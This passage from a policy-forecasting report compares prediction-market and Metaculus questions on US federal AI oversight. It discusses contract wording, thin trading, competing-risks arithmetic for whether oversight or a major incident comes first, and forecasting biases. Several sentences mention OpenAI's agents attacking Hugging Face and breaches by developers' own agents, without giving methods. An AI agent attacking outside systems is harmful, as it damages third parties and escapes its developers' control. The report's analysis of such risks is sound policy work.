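| Mandatory safety checks before 20 January 2029 | Metaculus | 35%, August 2025; 25%, November 2025 | Not listed | A federal law, regulation or executive order |
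| Federal veto over deployment before 2028 | Metaculus | 10%, June 2025 | 18 forecasters | A formal power to veto the deployment of frontier AI |
| A frontier model released in 2029 without outside evaluation | Metaculus | 60%, October 2025 | 49 forecasters | One release without a third-party test for dangerous capabilities |
| Testing and independent audits by 2028 | Manifold | 82%, December 2025 | 6 traders | A US policy requiring both |
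| Federal preemption by 3 January 2027 | Manifold | 38%, November 2025; 24%, March 2026 | 6 traders, then 13 | A law that expressly overrides, or penalises, at least some state AI regulation |
| Law regulating AI before 2026 | RAND | 1%, final forecast | Not listed | Binding, AI-specific requirements; resolved no |

Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* has the most recent forecast, made five days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Even that one predates the White House accord and the November elections.

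The elections should barely affect the questions about 2026, because the new Congress doesn't meet until 3 January 2027, but they could matter a good deal for the question about safety checks before January 2029. The forecast on that question predates the Illinois audit law and every publicly known breach by a developer's own agents, so forecasters might give a very different figure today.

### Which laws would count?

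Under Kalshi's contract terms, *AILEGISLATION*, the contract pays only if a law forbids the creation of products that use large language models, limits how companies train them, prevents some of their uses, or restricts trade in them with foreigners. The list doesn't include audits, safety frameworks or incident reports, so a law that required only a yearly outside audit would seem not to count, even though it would put level 2 oversight into federal law.

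Kalshi appears to read these terms literally. Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* (2025) explains that Kalshi's contract for 2025 stayed open after President Trump signed the Take It Down Act because that law regulates the publication of intimate images, not the creation, training, use or export of language models.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act is a harder case, because it combines audits with a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a dangerous model. The contract requires a bill that "imposes" a restriction, and the Act would only let the Secretary impose one later. If Trump signed it, companies could still train and sell every model that day as they had before. A trader could still argue that the suspension power itself limits how companies train or use models.

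Polymarket's rules also cover laws requiring AI systems to include mechanisms for human oversight of "their operation". The FRONTIER Act probably fails this test too, because an auditor who visits once a year oversees the company and is not a mechanism inside the system. But the word "oversight" leaves more room for dispute than anything in Kalshi's list.

Audits fit the Metaculus question on a safety statute much better. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, a play-money copy of the question, summarises the criteria. Mandatory risk assessments, safety evaluations and incident reports all count if they apply because of a model's general capability or its classification as general-purpose. Rules that apply only to a particular application or audience don't count.

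That exclusion makes a large difference if, for example, Congress bans companion chatbots for children but does nothing about frontier developers. The table compares how such a ban and the FRONTIER Act would fare under each set of rules, ignoring deadlines.

| Question | FRONTIER Act, July text | Ban on companion chatbots for children |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi: AI regulation | Probably not: it imposes no immediate ban or limit | Probably: it prevents a use |
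| Polymarket: AI safety bill | Probably not, but open to dispute | Probably: it prevents a use |
| Metaculus: safety statute or order | Yes: it requires evaluations and incident reports | No: it depends on the audience |
| Metaculus: safety checks | Very probably: it requires verifiers to assess models | Probably not |
| Metaculus: veto over deployment | Probably, though the power covers only imminent catastrophic risks | No |
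| RAND: law regulating AI | Yes: its requirements are binding and enforceable | Yes: it prohibits a use |
| Manifold: testing and audits | Yes | No |
| Manifold: preemption | Yes: it expressly overrides some state laws | Only if it also overrides state laws |

A high price on Kalshi could therefore mean that traders expect a law on children's safety, which National Law Review describes as one of the AI measures most likely to pass. The contract could pay out without any independent oversight, or pay nothing even if Congress required audits of every frontier developer. The RAND question also wouldn't distinguish between a children's safety law and an audit law, because it would count both.

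The AI restrictions closest to becoming law are three chip measures in the defence bill that Congress is finishing in December. These measures alone would probably not trigger a payment under Kalshi's trade clause, because they cover hardware and the clause covers language-model products and AI software.

### How little money moves these prices

As of 3 June, trading in Kalshi's contract totaled $31 over the previous 24 hours and $7,123 since it opened. Kalshi allows each member a position of up to $25,000, so one trader could have held a position larger than the contract's total trading to date.

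Polymarket's contract was larger, with 597 traders according to Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, but its price was also easy to move. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* records a seven-point fall in one day in May, to 23 percent, on about $150 of trading. The price fell from 28 percent in mid-May to 9 percent in early June on only about $1,300 of trading. That decline may reflect important information learned by a few people, or just one person selling.

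The price gap between the two exchanges is another sign of thin trading. On 3 June a trader could have bet against a law on Kalshi for about 83 cents and in favour of one on Polymarket for about 9 cents, or 92 cents in total before fees. The pair would have paid $1 if no law passed or if a law satisfied both exchanges' rules. It would have lost money mainly if Congress restricted foreign trade in AI software, which only Kalshi counts. In a busy market, traders seeking a nearly safe profit would soon have closed this gap. One obstacle is that Polymarket's international exchange claims to block American users, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

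Manifold's question about testing and independent audits has the most relevant wording, but its 82 percent estimate is some of the weakest evidence because only six people had traded, with play money. A month earlier, the much larger Metaculus crowd had given only 25 percent to mandatory safety checks, which should be easier to achieve because that question doesn't mention outside auditors. Neither Manifold's 82 percent nor the 50 percent on its *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* should change anyone's forecast. The pre-emption market had one trader and had probably never moved from its starting value.

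Some traders may be bots. On Manifold's copy of the safety statute question, an apparently automated account raised its estimate from 12 to 45 percent in May and bet 20 units of play money on the new estimate. It did so in response to a report that the White House was studying an order that would require models to be "proven safe" before release. Trump signed a voluntary order a few weeks later.

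### How the questions have resolved

Every question with a known result about a federal AI law in 2025 resolved no. Polymarket's contract on an AI safety bill resolved no after $128,900 of trading, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* also resolved no, with a final crowd forecast of 1 percent. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025) resolved no after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. Kalshi's contract for 2025 had fallen to 1 cent by December.

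This record is weak evidence of how skilful the forecasters are. The questions mostly depended on one fact, that Congress passed no general AI law in 2025, so they amount to little more than a single test. A forecast of 1 percent made just before the deadline is also easy to get right. A better test would compare forecasts made two years in advance with the results of many different bills, but too few questions on AI law have resolved to do that.

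The contracts about 2026 will probably resolve no as well. Less than four weeks remain, and none of the main oversight bills has passed either chamber. The Metaculus question could still resolve yes through an executive order, but the White House task force's recommendations are not due until about 1 February.

The export controls that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June apparently didn't resolve the Metaculus question, since it was still open in July. The controls restricted access to capable models, but the government imposed them under existing trade law rather than a new statute or executive order. The Polymarket contract on removing public access includes export controls, which helps explain why it stood at 44 percent soon afterwards. That price reflected what the administration might do with its existing powers, without any regular outside examination.

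### The dispute over the June order

A series of Polymarket contracts on federal review of new models shows how much a contract's resolution can depend on its wording, even after an event has happened. The contracts would pay if Trump created a federal "review process for the public release" of AI models by a given date. They did not require the process to be mandatory for companies.

Prices had been swinging on news reports for weeks. According to Octagon AI's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models?* (2026), Kalshi's own contract on an order before 2027 rose from 37 to 66 percent on 5 May, when Politico described a draft order. It fell to 48 percent the next day, after the Commerce Department had announced voluntary testing agreements with three more companies. Less than $2,500 had been traded on the contract by 9 May.

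Trump signed the order on 2 June, two days after the 31 May deadline of a Polymarket contract on whether he would order federal review of AI model releases. People had traded about $160,000 on that contract. The probability implied by the contract ending on 30 June rose from 18 to 94 percent in an hour, but had fallen to 60 percent by 4 June (Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by June 30?* (2026)). In mid-June it was 27 percent, according to *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by...?* (2026).

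Traders had presumably read the order by then. It sets up a voluntary review and gives the government up to 30 days with a model, cut from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The remaining uncertainty was mostly about whether a review that companies can refuse counted as a review process under the contract's rules. If the contract had paid out, a forecaster looking only at the result could have wrongly concluded that the United States had adopted compulsory testing.

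### Forecasts conditional on an incident

None of these platforms' questions on AI law is conditional on an AI incident, although conditional questions do exist. Before the 2024 election, for example, Metaculus forecasters considered whether federal reporting rules for AI models would remain in effect until the end of 2025 if Trump won.

An exchange could test the warning-shot hypothesis with a pair of contracts. The first would pay if Congress required outside audits within two years of an incident at threshold B, and would refund everyone if no such incident occurred. The second would cover the case of no incident. If the first traded at 40 cents and the second at 15, traders would think an audit law 25 percentage points more likely after an incident. The incident would not cause all of that difference, because a world with a serious incident probably also has more powerful models, which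 might lead Congress to act anyway.

A new law could make such contracts harder to offer. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* that on 19 November the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, the first bill on prediction markets to clear either chamber. It would bar contracts tied to terrorism, assassination, war or an individual's death. That would clearly put a contract on an AI-assisted terrorist attack at risk, but probably not one on a nationwide payments failure. The effect on a contract about a hospital failure that killed many patients is less clear.

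### The closest question

The Metaculus question on mandatory safety checks before 20 January 2029 is the closest to this report's question. Its deadline is three weeks after the end of 2028, and it covers national rules that would bind developers. Its 25 percent forecast is close to the estimate, based on vote counts in Congress, of about 20 percent for a federal law with at least level 2 oversight by the end of 2028.

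This agreement is weaker support than it looks. The Metaculus question is broader because an executive order or regulation would count, and so might a rule requiring companies to test their own models without any outsider. Its figure should therefore be higher than one for independent oversight by statute. But forecasters made it before the breaches and before Democrats won both chambers, so an updated forecast might well be higher. These differences may roughly cancel out, but a single old forecast isn't enough to check that.

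The question also leaves out the Illinois audits, because it covers only federal action. It would resolve when the rule was issued, so it can't help Omar, who waits for a finished examination. Sandman's question on releases in 2029 is more useful to him because it concerns what happens in practice. Forecasters gave a 60 percent chance that at least one frontier model would come out that year without an outside test for dangerous capabilities. However, voluntary tests would count, and a single developer that skipped testing could decide the result for the whole industry.

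A better question would specify the level of oversight, the stage of adoption, the size of the incident and the deadline. One possible wording is "Which will happen first by 31 December 2028: an outside examiner completes a safety examination that American law requires of a frontier developer, or an AI incident reaches threshold B?" Forecasters would divide 100 percent among oversight first, incident first and neither by the deadline. The rules would also have to name who decides whether AI caused the incident, since investigators could take months to agree and might miss the deadline.

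## How do the separate estimates combine into one probability?

The chance that oversight comes before a major incident depends on how likely each is and on the deadline. The estimates so far imply about an 11 percent chance that Congress requires outside audits by the end of 2028 and before any incident at threshold B, about a 37 percent chance that such an incident comes first, and a 52 percent chance that neither happens by then.

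### The race formula

An event's hazard rate is the yearly rate at which it occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. Here *a* is the hazard rate for the adoption of oversight and *i* is the rate for a major incident. We assume for now that both are constant.

In a very short time dt, oversight is adopted with probability a × dt and an incident occurs with probability i × dt, so the chance of neither is 1 − (a + i) × dt. Multiplying these chances over every short interval up to time t gives e^(−(a + i)t), the chance that neither has happened by time t (e is about 2.718).

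For oversight to come first at time t, nothing can have happened before then, and oversight has to arrive in the next short interval. The chance of that is e^(−(a+i)t) × a × dt. Adding up these chances from today until a deadline T years away gives the formula:

P(oversight first) = a/(a+i) × (1 − e^(−(a+i)T))

The chance that the incident comes first has the same formula, but with i instead of a in the numerator. The chance that neither happens by time T is e^(−(a+i)T).

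Medical statisticians use this formula when a patient could experience one of several events. *Understanding competing risks* (Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues, 2011) explains it in two steps. The sum of the rates determines when the first event happens, and their ratio determines which event it is. The second part of the formula is therefore the chance that either event happens by the deadline, and a/(a+i) is the chance that the first event is oversight.

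### Two worked examples

Suppose, for illustration, that in any given year a federal mandate has a 15 percent chance of being adopted and a major incident has a 5 percent chance of occurring. A probability p over t years corresponds to a rate of −ln(1−p)/t, where ln is the natural logarithm, so the mandate's rate a is 0.163 and the incident's rate i is 0.051. Over four years, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one happens. The mandate comes first in 76 percent of those cases, which gives a 44 percent chance that it is adopted within four years and before any major incident.

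| Yearly chance of a mandate | Yearly chance of an incident | Oversight first | Incident first | Neither in four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 44% | 14% | 43% |
| 15% | 30% | 27% | 60% | 13% |

(The first row adds up to 101 percent because of rounding.)

Congress is equally likely to act in both rows, but oversight is much less likely to come first in the second row because an incident often happens before it. A forecaster who ignored incidents would calculate a 48 percent chance of a mandate within four years in both rows. Jones, Epstein and García-Mochón (2017), in *A Procedure for Deriving Formulas to Convert Transition Rates to Probabilities*, warn that this shortcut is always wrong when events compete. The error is 4 percentage points in the first row and 21 in the second.

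### Turning forecasts into yearly rates

Forecasts with different deadlines are easier to compare as yearly rates. The Metaculus forecast for mandatory safety checks was 25 percent in November 2025, with 3.2 years to go, which equals about 9 percent a year. The August 2025 forecast of 35 percent equals about 13 percent a year. At that rate, the shorter time left would have lowered the forecast only to about 33 percent by November, so most of the fall to 25 percent reflected a change of mind.

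Converting a forecast to an annual rate can also mislead. In late July 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a federal AI safety statute or executive order that year at 21 percent. With five months left, the same rate over a full year would give a 42 percent chance, far above the other question's 9 percent. The forecasters may have thought that a new order was close, or that something the government had already done might count. Neither reason would justify assuming the same rate for 2027 and 2028.

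The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and people with unusually good forecasting records, has asked one panel about both sides of a similar race. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave these forecasts:

- a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030;
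- a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050;
- a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, happens by 2031.

Together, the last two estimates imply about a 16 percent chance of the harmful event by 2031. If "by" means by the end of the year, the annual rates are about 15 percent for a restriction and 3 percent for the event, so the restriction would come first about five times out of six. But multiplying two medians gives only a rough idea of what the panel thinks. A European restriction would also count, even if Congress did nothing.

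Metaculus forecasters expected much more harm than the expert panel. On one question, 41 forecasters put the chance of an AI malfunction causing at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032 at 40 percent. Almost any such event would also meet the panel's lower threshold, yet the panel gave only about a 16 percent chance of reaching that threshold over nearly the same period. The two groups therefore disagree about how dangerous AI is, not just about how to define an incident. On a related question, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely* (Dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), which covered AI cyberattacks before 2025, the Metaculus crowd correctly gave a very low chance.

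### The race to the end of 2028

Based on vote counts in Congress, the estimated chance of a federal law with at least level 2 oversight was 14 percent if no incident at threshold B occurs, and 20 percent if laws passed after an incident are included. The 14 percent figure is the right one for estimating whether the law or the incident comes first, because a law passed in response to an incident comes second. The estimated chance of an incident at threshold B was 40 percent.

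Both estimates cover the same period, so they don't need to be converted to yearly rates. The logarithms give 0.151 for the law and 0.511 for the incident. The chance that at least one happens is 48 percent, and the law comes first in 23 percent of those cases.

| Incident that counts | Chance of the incident by the end of 2028 | Law first | Incident first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold B, only agents acting without human direction | 15% | 13% | 14% | 73% |
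| Threshold B, main estimate | 40% | 11% | 37% | 52% |
| Threshold B, any attack in which AI helped | 60% | 9% | 56% | 34% |
| Threshold C | 5% | 20% | 4% | 76% |

The chance that an incident comes first depends heavily on how threshold B is defined, but the chance that a law comes first stays between 9 and 13 percent. Congress is unlikely to act by 2028, whichever definition is used.

The last row uses the 20 percent figure because a law passed after an incident at threshold B could still come before an incident at threshold C. This makes the law almost twice as likely to come first as in the main estimate, even though the forecast for Congress is the same.

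The 14 and 20 percent estimates also seem consistent with each other. A law comes before an incident in 11 percent of cases, so laws that follow one must account for the other 9 percent or so. For that to happen, Congress would have to pass a law by the deadline after about a quarter of incidents. The historical cases suggested a rate of about 40 percent within two years of an incident, but most incidents in this period would leave Congress less time than that, so a quarter seems reasonable.

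### When the rates change

Congress is more likely to act at certain times, such as when it is finishing a defence bill, so a forecaster can divide the period into months and give each month its own rates for oversight and for a major incident. For each month, the forecaster multiplies the chance that neither has happened yet by the chance that oversight arrives that month before an incident does. The sum of these products is the chance that oversight comes first.

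The federal estimate depends little on the year in which Congress could pass the law. The law's chance of coming before a major incident would be about 12 percent if Congress could pass it only in 2027, and about 10 percent if only in 2028, because an incident would have an extra year in which to happen first.

A delay matters more to Omar, who is waiting for the first Illinois audit. Under the main estimate, an incident at threshold B has about a 23 percent chance of happening before the audit requirement begins in January 2028.

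Hospital data give some support for assuming constant rates. *Relaxing the assumption of constant transition rates in a multi-state model* compares that assumption with more flexible methods on data where the rates changed. The basic probabilities were similar, but assuming constant rates made predictions that started partway through a hospital stay less accurate. A forecaster should therefore re-estimate the rates each year, not just reduce the time remaining.

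More capable AI could raise both rates, because it could do more damage and could also frighten governments into acting. Allignol and colleagues describe changes that move both rates in the same direction as the hardest to interpret. Suppose that in the first worked example, more capable models tripled the rate of incidents and raised the rate of oversight by half. The chance of an incident coming first would rise from 14 to 31 percent, and the chance of oversight coming first would rise from 44 to 49 percent. Both could rise because the chance that neither happens would fall by more than half.

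Nobody can measure how closely the two rates are linked, because there is only one history to observe. A forecaster who is unsure of a rate can calculate the chance of each outcome for every plausible value of that rate, then average the results, weighting each by how likely that value is. If the yearly chance of an incident is equally likely to be 5 or 30 percent, the two worked examples average to 36 percent for oversight first, 37 percent for an incident first and 28 percent for neither. If four years then passed with neither event, the forecaster should become 77 percent confident that the lower rate was correct.

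### What a warning shot changes

At a workshop in 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried to estimate how an AI disaster would affect regulation. Participants gave a 10 percent chance that the United States would restrict the computing power used to train AI by 2025, or 30 percent if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first. If both figures covered the same length of time, they would imply that a catastrophe more than triples the rate at which such restrictions are adopted. But only five or six people answered each question on average, and the definition of a catastrophe was loose. A disaster qualified if it led a senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly.

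Suppose an incident triples the rate at which Congress adopts oversight. In the second worked example, the chance of a mandate within four years would rise from 48 to 68 percent, but the chance that one comes before the incident would stay at 27 percent, because all the extra mandates come after it. *Basic parametric analysis for a multi-state model in hospital epidemiology* (von Cube, Schumacher and Wolkewitz, 2017) describes a model of hospital infections with the same property. A patient's chance of going home without catching an infection doesn't depend on what happens to patients who do catch one.

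Smaller incidents, by contrast, can speed up oversight before the major incident happens. In the second example, if a series of breaches at threshold A raised the yearly chance of a mandate from 15 to 25 percent, the chance that oversight comes before an incident at threshold B would rise from 27 to 41 percent. The breaches of 2026 may already have had some of this effect. They may also have lowered the rate of worse incidents, since OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their safeguards afterwards.

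### Errors in judging the rates

**Overconfidence.** Practised forecasters can be well calibrated, meaning that events they call 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) found that thousands of forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points on average. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that forecasters who do well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones. It cites an analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts.

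Expertise may be a poor reason to trust someone's estimate of a or i. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) cites a review by Atanasov and Himmelstein, who found that accuracy on past questions best predicted a forecaster's success and that measures of expertise were the weakest of the five types of predictor they compared.

**Neglect of base rates.** In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to judge from short personality sketches whether someone was an engineer or a lawyer. They told some participants that 70 percent of the group were engineers and others that only 30 percent were, but this made little difference to the answers. A forecaster who has read a detailed account of the FRONTIER Act could similarly overlook how often Congress passes comparable laws. It is safer to start with that rate and then adjust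 for the details of the bill.

A detailed story can seem more likely than the broader event that includes it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman describe asking one group of professional forecasters at a 1982 conference how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group's estimates were on average more than three times as high, even though the second event could not happen without the first. Prices in thinly traded markets can contain similar errors. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* records a 55 percent chance of AI killing at least 1,000 people and a 56 percent chance of it killing at least 10,000.

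Long lists of scenarios can also inflate the total. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes. Treating those 18 risks as independent would give at least an 85 percent chance of one or more catastrophes, which is too high because the same powerful model could cause several of them. It helps to estimate the overall chance separately and compare it with the combined figure.

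Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972. *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975) reports that students later tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had occurred. Vague terms make this kind of misremembering easier. Someone who predicted "a major AI incident" could now claim they meant the attack on Hugging Face, and someone who predicted "oversight" could point to the White House accord.

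Written definitions reduce this problem but don't remove it. The June export controls on Anthropic's models, which came shortly after the Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed, did not count as a restriction on a release because the models were already out. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds that the attack on Hugging Face could plausibly qualify as a "serious incident" under European law only as serious harm to property or the environment. People can also disagree about whether an event has already happened. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes an expert on the MIT panel who called its question "severely flawed," saying AI had already done substantial harm, for example to designers who had lost work. Forecasters will find it harder to change their definitions later if they record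 in advance how they would count borderline cases like these.
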